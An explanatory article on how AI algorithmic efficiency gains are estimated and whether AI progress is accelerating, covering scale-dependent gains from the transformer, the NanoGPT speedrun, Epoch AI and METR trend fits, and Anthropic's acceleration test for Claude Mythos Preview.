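| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | Capability after post-training, but mostly pretraining compute | Mostly frontier |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× (95%, across three families) | Capability after post-training, but mostly pretraining compute | Frontier |
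| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%, by judgement) | The whole of training | Not separated |
| MIRI | 16× (median) to 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (80%, by judgement) | Capability after post-training, but mostly pretraining compute | Catching up |

All five intervals include every value from 2 to 6, so the estimates don't contradict one another. Much of the difference between the central figures comes from what they cover. A study of pretraining loss leaves out gains from post-training, where reasoning models alone brought a large gain. MIRI's figures are higher still because they describe followers.

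Two less formal estimates fall at the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It also cites a study that estimated about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

Rates of efficiency gain calculated over short periods can be absurdly high. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. The comparison shows only that two companies used different amounts of compute at about the same time. Treating it as a monthly rate of progress would imply a 244 million-fold gain in a year.

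### Differences between laboratories

Those differences can bias the more elaborate estimates too. The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all models published on the same date have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that each laboratory decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how good its algorithms are.

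The bias can go either way. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, part of the algorithms' effect is attributed to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better algorithms let a laboratory lead the field with less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. He warns that the size of these errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

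Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent on data in the scaling law, while the fit to published models gave about 0.04. Efficiency growth is calculated by dividing by β, so the growth rate could be about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce it from 2.7 times a year to a gain of about 12% a year.

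Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original paper attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data. Ho accepts that the objection is potentially devastating but still finds several-fold yearly gains plausible, partly because direct comparisons support them. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. A correction down to 12% therefore looks too large, at least if better data count as part of efficiency.

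Estimates that derive the return to compute from model families with a fixed training recipe avoid this error, but they rely on only two or three families. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms.

### What the residual contains

All of these methods share a limitation. They treat any gain in capability that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with total factor productivity, which is also a residual. In the simplest version, capability is C = A · T, where T is training compute, so A is C/T. Anything that raises capability without being counted in T therefore raises A.

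Unreported compute can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. If a developer reports 10²⁴ operations of pretraining but not the equal amount used for post-training, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. This doesn't affect the measured yearly rate of improvement if the unreported share stays constant. But if the share grows, as it may well have done since reasoning models arrived, some of the measured progress comes from using more compute.

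Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT required BERT to be trained first, so the total compute was about 103% of BERT's. Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't increase the capability that a given amount of compute can reach. Including distillation is therefore appropriate when measuring catch-up but misleading when measuring progress at the frontier.

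Known distillation does not seem to account for the frontier estimates. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis and found a sixfold yearly gain. When they included those models and used one more model family to estimate k, the gain was fivefold. The check is incomplete because developers often don't disclose distillation, so some models in the main analysis may have learned from larger ones.

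### Better data or better algorithms

The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. According to the Epoch AI essay, developers used to train on raw web text and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks they want models to do well. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks on which models practise. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025.

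The size of the measured gains supports the argument. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho doubts that the differences between their designs account for a gain that large. Thirtyfold gains from distillation and further gains from synthetic data would help to explain the rest. Training compute grew little in the year before his essay, and he thinks better data explains that year's progress more easily than the scaling-up of older methods does.

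Ho is not fully convinced, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. His earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, offers only weak support. It compared a 2012 network with GPT-3 and attributed 16.8% of the improvement to more efficient use of data and 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters, but Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse which share is larger. The paper also says it cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

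A more telling approach is to hold the data constant. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a reply to Ho's essay, put algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year with data and model size fixed. Over nine years that comes to about 70-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the fit to published models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, with Gundlach as lead author, likewise found that known innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. These results make it unlikely that a steady stream of new algorithms produced the whole measured gain. They do not show that data produced the rest, because the savings from some algorithms grow with scale.

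The source of the data matters more to the question of compounding than its label. Text and exercises bought from contractors are an outside input, and laboratories have bought more of them as their budgets have grown. When earlier models write the data, however, existing capability helps produce the next gain. A residual combines the effects of both kinds of data, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

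### A rate without a cause

Some of the apparent steadiness comes from the method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used an equation that assumes exponential growth, so the constant doubling time was not a finding. The paper did test whether the pace changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after each date, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes.

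Published estimates of efficiency gains rose from threefold in 2024 to tenfold in 2026, but the later figures cover more of the development process, so the rise is not evidence of acceleration. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, but showing this would require applying one method consistently to both periods.

Even a perfectly measured threefold gain every year could have several causes. In Jones's research equation, constant effort with φ at 1 gives the same curve as steadily growing effort with φ below 1. A few old methods that save more compute at larger scale could also produce this curve as training runs grow, without any new discoveries.

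Effort grew during the period these studies cover. Hernandez and Brown cite figures for private investment in AI start-ups of $7 billion in 2012 and $40 billion in 2018, an increase of about 34% a year. They think rising investment was probably important in keeping efficiency growing at the rate they measured.

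## Whether efficiency gains multiply together

People often think of the 22,000-fold gain estimated for language models as the product of many successive discoveries. This assumes that separate improvements multiply, so that a method that halves the compute needed for a given result and another that cuts it to a third together cut it to a sixth. It also assumes that each improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which effective compute relies on too. If both assumptions were true, researchers could test each new method on a small model, using little compute, and multiply the results to find how much compute the methods would save on a large one.

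*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT led by Hans Gundlach, tested both assumptions by training models instead of comparing published ones, and found that neither held.

### Removing improvements one at a time

The group began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they put back one older component and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

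| Newer component | Older component | What it controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | How each artificial neuron responds to its input | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | Where the model rescales its internal values | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | How it rescales them | 1.09× |
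| Cosine schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | How the size of the training steps changes over time | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying the individual gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times. But when the group put all the older components back at once, the resulting model, which was close to the original 2017 transformer, needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries what it has read in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier word directly. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency from the LSTM to the modern transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. The prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both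 comparisons, so nearly all of the error comes from the changes made since 2017.

The group's explanation is that the parts of a modern model suit one another. Similarly, a Ford Model T's engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in the Model T. Suppose two components do nothing alone but together halve the compute needed. Removing either one doubles the compute, so multiplying the two ablation results gives a fourfold gain, when the real gain is twofold. Adding each component separately to the older model would produce no gain at all. The shortfall is therefore what one would expect if newer methods depend on one another, and doesn't mean that they interfere with one another.

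The size of the shortfall is less certain than its existence. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to training runs at many sizes. Individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which nearly eliminates the shortfall in the first comparison and increases it in the second.

### A multiplier that grows with compute

In the earlier worked example of a compute-equivalent gain, the two loss curves had the same exponent and the gain was 2.95 at every scale. To find out whether real methods behave this way, the MIT group trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. For each family they fitted the curve

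L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

where C is the number of training operations, 1.9 is the irreducible loss and α is the scaling exponent. A larger α means that the rest of the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Model family | A | α | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% |

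The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 act almost like a constant factor. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. Setting the losses of an LSTM and a modern transformer equal and solving for the ratio of their compute gives

gain = (A_L / A_T)^(1/α_L) · C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

where L stands for the LSTM, T for the transformer, and C is now the transformer's compute. The last exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. With these rounded figures, the gain is about 15 at 10¹⁶ operations, 91 at 10¹⁸, 540 at 10²⁰ and 3,300 at 10²². Nobody improves the transformer anywhere in this calculation. It gets further ahead because each additional operation is worth more to it than to the LSTM.

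A second gain, from dividing the training budget better between model size and amount of text, depends on scale for a different reason. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 putting most of a larger budget into the model, so a hundredfold budget would buy a model about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate, roughly tenfold each. The older advice was nearly right for the budgets Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but became worse as budgets grew. According to a formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the correction saves only about 7% at 10¹⁸ operations but is worth a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²².

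The paper takes 1.3 × 10²² operations as the compute of a notable model in 2023 and divides the total gain over LSTMs at that scale into three parts. The parts multiply together to give the total, so their shares add up to 100% only when measured in logarithms.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
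| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. The group suggests that better data, better ways of splitting text into units and many small innovations could make up the difference.

Although one discovery accounts for 72% of the progress, most of the factor of 352 appeared after the discovery, as training runs grew. How large a discovery looks depends on the scale at which people use it, so it would be partly wrong to treat this one as a single enormous draw from a heavy-tailed distribution.

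### One series of models, two growth rates

Scale-dependent gains also make the rate of progress depend on the reference method. In the paper's example, a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer each year, using more compute but never changing the method. These models use only some of their parameters for each word, while a dense transformer uses all of them. Based on other researchers' comparisons, the group assumes that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as dense ones at every scale. In the table, compute grows fourfold a year, and the gain over LSTMs starts at an arbitrary 1,000.

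| Year | Training compute | Gain over LSTMs | Gain over dense transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 1 | 4 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 2 | 16 | 2,660× | 2× |
| 3 | 64 | 4,330× | 2× |

Algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense transformers. (The 63% is the paper's figure; the rounded exponents would give about 70% with fourfold compute growth.) Both results are correct, but only the second shows whether the current method has improved. The first shows how much compute an outdated method would need to keep up, so it can grow exponentially even if researchers have discovered nothing for three years.

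The zero depends on the assumption about mixture-of-experts models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of these models over dense ones also grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other, so the studies disagree about its size. If either is right, efficiency in the example rises relative to dense transformers too. It would still be flat relative to an earlier model of the same design, so the argument still holds, but even less of the past gain would have come from constant multipliers.

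This matters for the earlier test of compounding, which looks for faster growth after a jump in knowledge while research effort stays constant. Suppose a field switches from LSTMs to transformers while its training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. Effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, also grew fourfold a year before the switch. At the switch it jumps, and then it grows about 6.5-fold a year (4 × 1.63). An observer might conclude that new knowledge had begun to speed up the discovery of more knowledge. But the faster growth would end as soon as training compute stopped rising. The test is valid only if both training compute and research effort stay constant.

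Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper to show how much this could matter. The total gain was 21,400-fold at 2025 levels of compute, but the same discoveries gave a 155-fold gain when compute was held at 10¹⁸ operations.

Growing compute may also make scale-dependent methods easier to discover. In a small experiment, a new method with a modest advantage can perform worse than a carefully tuned old one. Forethought supposes that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then outperform an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. By this argument, larger compute budgets increase both the number of methods that people notice and the value of each one, even without help from earlier discoveries.

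### How far the small experiments reach

The largest models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. They ended at roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude.

To see how much errors in the exponents matter over that distance, the group varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The earlier version of the paper estimated the gain at 6,930-fold, about twice the present figure. The exponents have narrow confidence intervals, at most ±0.001, but these show only how well the curves fit the measured points, not whether the curves hold beyond those points.

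Poor tuning could also have biased the exponents. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might improve the LSTM's curve and shrink the gap. Tuning has narrowed a similar gap between optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. An older optimiser seemed far worse than the standard one for transformers until researchers found that smaller batches of data and other settings removed much of the difference. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Droppo and Elibol, whom the paper cites, found in 2021 that transformers for speech also had a steeper curve than LSTMs, but Bansal and colleagues found little difference in exponents between transformers and LSTM hybrids in 2022.

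The finding that a few changes produced most of the progress is more secure than the estimate of total progress. In every variation the group tried, the transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the measured gain. However, this covers only the changes they measured, and they did not vary the training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* varies both, comparing model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Despite its title, the essay calls it naive to conclude that most progress between 2019 and 2024 was just better data engineering. The benefit of better data can also grow or shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helps at small budgets but is worse than no filtering at large ones.

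The historical estimate also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Forethought thinks the gain from the reinforcement learning behind them probably depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it for succeeding. No experiment has measured how that gain varies with compute.

### Eighty-two records in the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contributors try to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold speedup according to a July post by METR (2026). On average, each record made training about 4% faster.

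Each contributor starts from the current record, so the speedups multiply by definition, whatever each change would have done alone. The contest shows that people can keep finding changes that help on top of all the earlier ones. It isn't evidence that the changes are independent, so it doesn't contradict the ablations.

The first 19 records brought roughly a 14-fold speedup, mostly by applying methods that other researchers had already published. The next 63 cut the remaining time by 57%, and none of them contributed more than 8%. In an April note, METR (2026) split the 31-fold speedup from the first 77 records by where the ideas came from: 6.7-fold from techniques imported directly, 3.0-fold from adaptations and 1.6-fold from inventions. Shallow and moderately difficult changes together gave about a 21-fold speedup. Record 12, for example, gained 30% largely by switching to a newly released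 software library. AI agents share the credit for four of the 77 records.

The effort needed for each improvement has been surprisingly steady. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind every record. Since record 19, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of labour, and training time has roughly halved over that period. In Jones's equation, constant effort per percentage gain corresponds to a φ of about 1, assuming λ is 1. The contributors said their tools and intuition had improved, but good ideas had become harder to find.

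That is some of the most direct evidence that existing knowledge can keep research productive, but it covers only one doubling and rests on rough estimates of people's time. METR doubts that the effort required would stay constant over a wider range. The estimates also leave out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. Original changes took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as copied ones, and the first 19 records probably seemed to take little effort because other people had already done the research.

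Many of these gains carry over to somewhat larger models. Gundlach found similar speedups at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger in the small model. The optimiser Muon, which first appeared in record 3, was later used to train large models including Kimi K2. A method can be useful in large models without improving with scale, because the same percentage saving is worth more money in a larger run. Other tricks work only at one size, and the contest's founder has said some of the innovations are unlikely to scale.

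The speedrun results also suggest that the MIT experiments missed some gains. Gundlach calculates that the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain at this scale for 2019 to 2023, whereas the speedrun implies 6.77-fold. He attributes part of the difference to tricks that suit only the contest, but thinks the experiments probably also left out real innovations. The contest fixes model size and target loss, so it could not have revealed a gain like the transformer's. Small gains can accumulate at one scale while a few old discoveries become more valuable as scale increases.

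### The compute needed to develop new methods

Even if the largest gains appear only at scale, finding them may not require enormous experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, around 300 times fewer than the 2023 model for which the MIT group calculates a 352-fold gain. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training. Several of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that the new version ran faster.

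About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress much. That conclusion is about whether researchers would discover innovations, not how much they would gain from them. Under such a limit, researchers might still have invented the transformer, but its advantage over LSTMs would have stayed much smaller.

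His figures also leave out much of the cost because they cover only published successes. They omit the earlier failed experiments and the later work of confirming that a method still helps in a large model, which may be the expensive part for a scale-dependent method. They also omit closed laboratories, which run some of the largest experiments.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, which implies that spending on the experiments behind each innovation nearly doubled annually. New methods may be getting harder to find, or researchers may just as easily have used more compute because they had more. Barnett did not measure how much each innovation was worth, so we can't tell which from his data.

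## Two departures from trend: the change of 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview

Since 2024 the best AI models have improved about twice as fast as before, which is a slope change. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's trend and looks like a level jump. Either could be an early sign that AI is speeding up its own development, but both also have explanations that don't involve compounding.

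### Four measures and eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics tests, from school competitions to research problems, into one index. The fourth was an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, writing y for the measure and t for time.

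| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A level jump, a slope change or both when reasoning models arrived |
| A line with at most one break | The slope may change once | One slope change at a date that the data determine |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Slight, continuing acceleration |
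| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Continuing acceleration, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | A rate that rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a rigid one, so Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to only the early data, which for the ECI meant models up to June 2024, and measured the prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also dropped observations in turn to check whether the ranking depended on a single AI model.

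On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break might have gone unnoticed.

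The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. The curve that predicted best also relies on hindsight, because nobody fitting curves in early 2024 would have known to treat reasoning models separately. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence about the shape of the change.

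In an earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the size of the change on the ECI. It fitted two lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the 17 models that had led the index since December 2021. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. The 90% range for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two joined lines scored better than a single straight line 80 to 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters.

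Whether the pace has kept rising since then matters more for compounding. The scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 suggest that it hasn't. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In terms of effective compute, this is still exponential growth, at a faster rate than before 2024. But if the pace had kept rising at all strongly, the second rate would have been visibly higher than the first.

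### The date of the break

The best-fitting breakpoint on the ECI was 8 April 2024, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the end of that range.

Part of the mismatch arises because the fit required the two lines to meet. The September 2026 analysis doesn't require this. On the day o1-preview came out, its line for reasoning models starts at 137.3, while its line for other models is at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. The lines cross in early February 2024 if they are extended backwards, so a fit that allows a change of slope but no jump will tend to date the change several months too early.

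But models without reasoning training also began improving faster. In the same data, their best score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. These scores have wide error bars, and GPT-4 may have been so far ahead in 2023 that its rivals needed a year to catch up. Still, 11 points a year is closer to the reasoning models' later pace than to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning models over the whole period.

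Some of these models may have benefited indirectly from reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 partly on the output of a reasoning model, although V3 was not at the frontier. Such indirect benefits can't explain gains made before September 2024, which more likely came from better data or an earlier, less visible use of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and a developer can use it without teaching the model to reason at length before answering.

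### METR's doubling times

The acceleration looks larger on METR's measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the doubling time of the 50% time horizon over three overlapping periods.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

In March 2026 METR corrected the statistical model behind these estimates, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. At the fastest rate, horizons double about eight times in two years, so even if the full 20% cut applied only to the newest models, the doubling time would lengthen by only a few days.

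The size of the change in pace depends more on the data and on where the break is placed. Using an earlier version of METR's data, Epoch AI found that growth in the logarithm of the horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR's own table implies that this growth rate more than doubled. Both estimates rely on few models, whose horizons have wide confidence intervals. In the earlier data, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

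Later models have made the trend harder to judge. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, but its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. At one doubling every 89 days, a horizon of 12 hours in February would become about 19 by early April, so "at least 16" fits both the existing trend and a large jump above it. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at the 50% success rate but on trend or slightly below it at 80%.

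### The gain from reasoning models

Epoch AI estimated how much reasoning contributed by calculating its compute-equivalent gain. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on, would have needed to match o1's score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o.

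This is a gain in training compute only, and reasoning models cost more to use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much output with extended thinking on. Epoch AI compared results with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly half of the gain to the new training and half to the longer thinking. It also had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

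Reasoning improved results on most of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, but about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. It barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. A factor of 10 is close to the 7.2-fold estimate for the transformer but far below the 352-fold gain over LSTMs at large scale.

A single tenfold gain can explain a one-time jump in the ECI, but it can't by itself keep the slope higher for two years. Ho and colleagues' average estimate is that ten times the compute adds about 8 or 9 points to the ECI. The gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning lines has grown by nearly 8 points a year. To sustain that, developers have needed something close to another tenfold gain every year, on top of the older rate of progress.

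### Explanations for the faster slope

Scaling up reinforcement learning could have supplied those further gains. In its notes on training compute, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4 three months later. An activity that starts so small can at first grow very fast without adding much to total training compute. If it began at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold a year while pretraining stayed the same, the total would rise by 9% in the first year and about 80% in the second, then grow 5.5 times larger in the third.

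If this is the main cause, the acceleration should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. Some observers expected it to fade in 2026 or 2027, but the ECI frontier shows no slowdown up to September 2026. Developers may have kept finding better ways to use the compute, or reinforcement learning may have only just begun to take up a large share of the budget.

Faster growth in total training compute is a less convincing explanation. Epoch AI's central estimates are 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out 29 months later. Compute therefore grew about 3-fold, or 1.6-fold a year, which would account for roughly 4 of the 24 ECI points between the two models. Both estimates are uncertain, but even if GPT-4's compute were at the bottom of its range and GPT-5's at the top, the resulting 24-fold rise would explain only about half of the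 improvement. Other inputs grew quickly, including the compute used to answer questions and spending on training data. Better data bought from outside could have steepened the trend without any help from earlier AI systems.

Some of the acceleration could also come from the measures, because laboratories concentrate on programming and mathematics, and the ECI contains many tests of both. However, the uneven difficulty of METR's tasks should have worked against an acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian's results imply that horizons should lengthen easily between 2 and 30 minutes, a range the leading models were crossing in 2023 and 2024, before and during the change of slope. The faster growth came afterwards, on tasks that were harder to master.

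The remaining possible explanation is AI-assisted research, but the dates are strong evidence against it. In April 2024, the longest time horizon METR had measured for any model was under 9 minutes. Even o1-preview's was only 22 minutes. Coding agents capable of sustained work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, came out in 2025, after the faster trend had begun. Systems that could not reliably finish a half-hour programming task are unlikely to have doubled the field's pace.

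Earlier models could still have contributed without acting as researchers. Developers were already using them to write training text and judge the answers of newer models, which is a weak form of compounding. AI agents may also have helped sustain the faster rate after 2025. But the rate has held steady at 15 points a year since the break, so AI's contribution is unlikely to have grown quickly unless something else was slowing down at the same time.

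### The argument that progress is levelling off

A steep stretch of progress can also be the middle of an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises faster and faster until its inflection point and then levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. They put the inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but found an inflection far in the future.

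The two results differ partly because METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself. In their fit, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts far more than a threefold error on a three-minute horizon, so the most recent models largely determine the curve. Their typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because it judges both curves by the error that theirs was fitted to minimise.

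Their more interesting model treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. When one technology levels off, the next is still rising, so the product can look exponential for a long time. The product flattens only after the last technology has passed its inflection. In this model, the inflection was in November 2024 for base models and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, the change of 2024 was the arrival of the second S-curve, for reasoning, and continued growth requires a third.

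Later results have ruled out the simple sigmoid. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's longest horizon just before June 2025 was about an hour and a half, so the ceiling should be about three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the study, had a central estimate well above that, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR's revised tasks explain part of the difference, but they raised GPT-5's horizon only from 137 to 214 minutes, which is too little to explain a fourfold overshoot.

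The two-technology model is harder to dismiss because its curve stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026, and by then the leading models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. The ECI, an indirect check, kept rising through the summer of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a plateau that had already begun, but it is consistent with one that begins in 2027. Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. Their first curve failed, but the idea that fast growth comes from successive technologies, each with a limit, remains reasonable.

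### How Anthropic measured the Mythos jump

Anthropic introduced a test for acceleration in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model in April 2026. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so Anthropic wanted to know whether its own pace had changed. It built a version of the ECI, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's ECI scores.

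The method has three steps:

1. Plot the AECI of each Anthropic model that advanced the company's frontier against its date.
2. Choose an earlier model as the breakpoint and fit one line before it and another after it.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the line after that break covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one new model.

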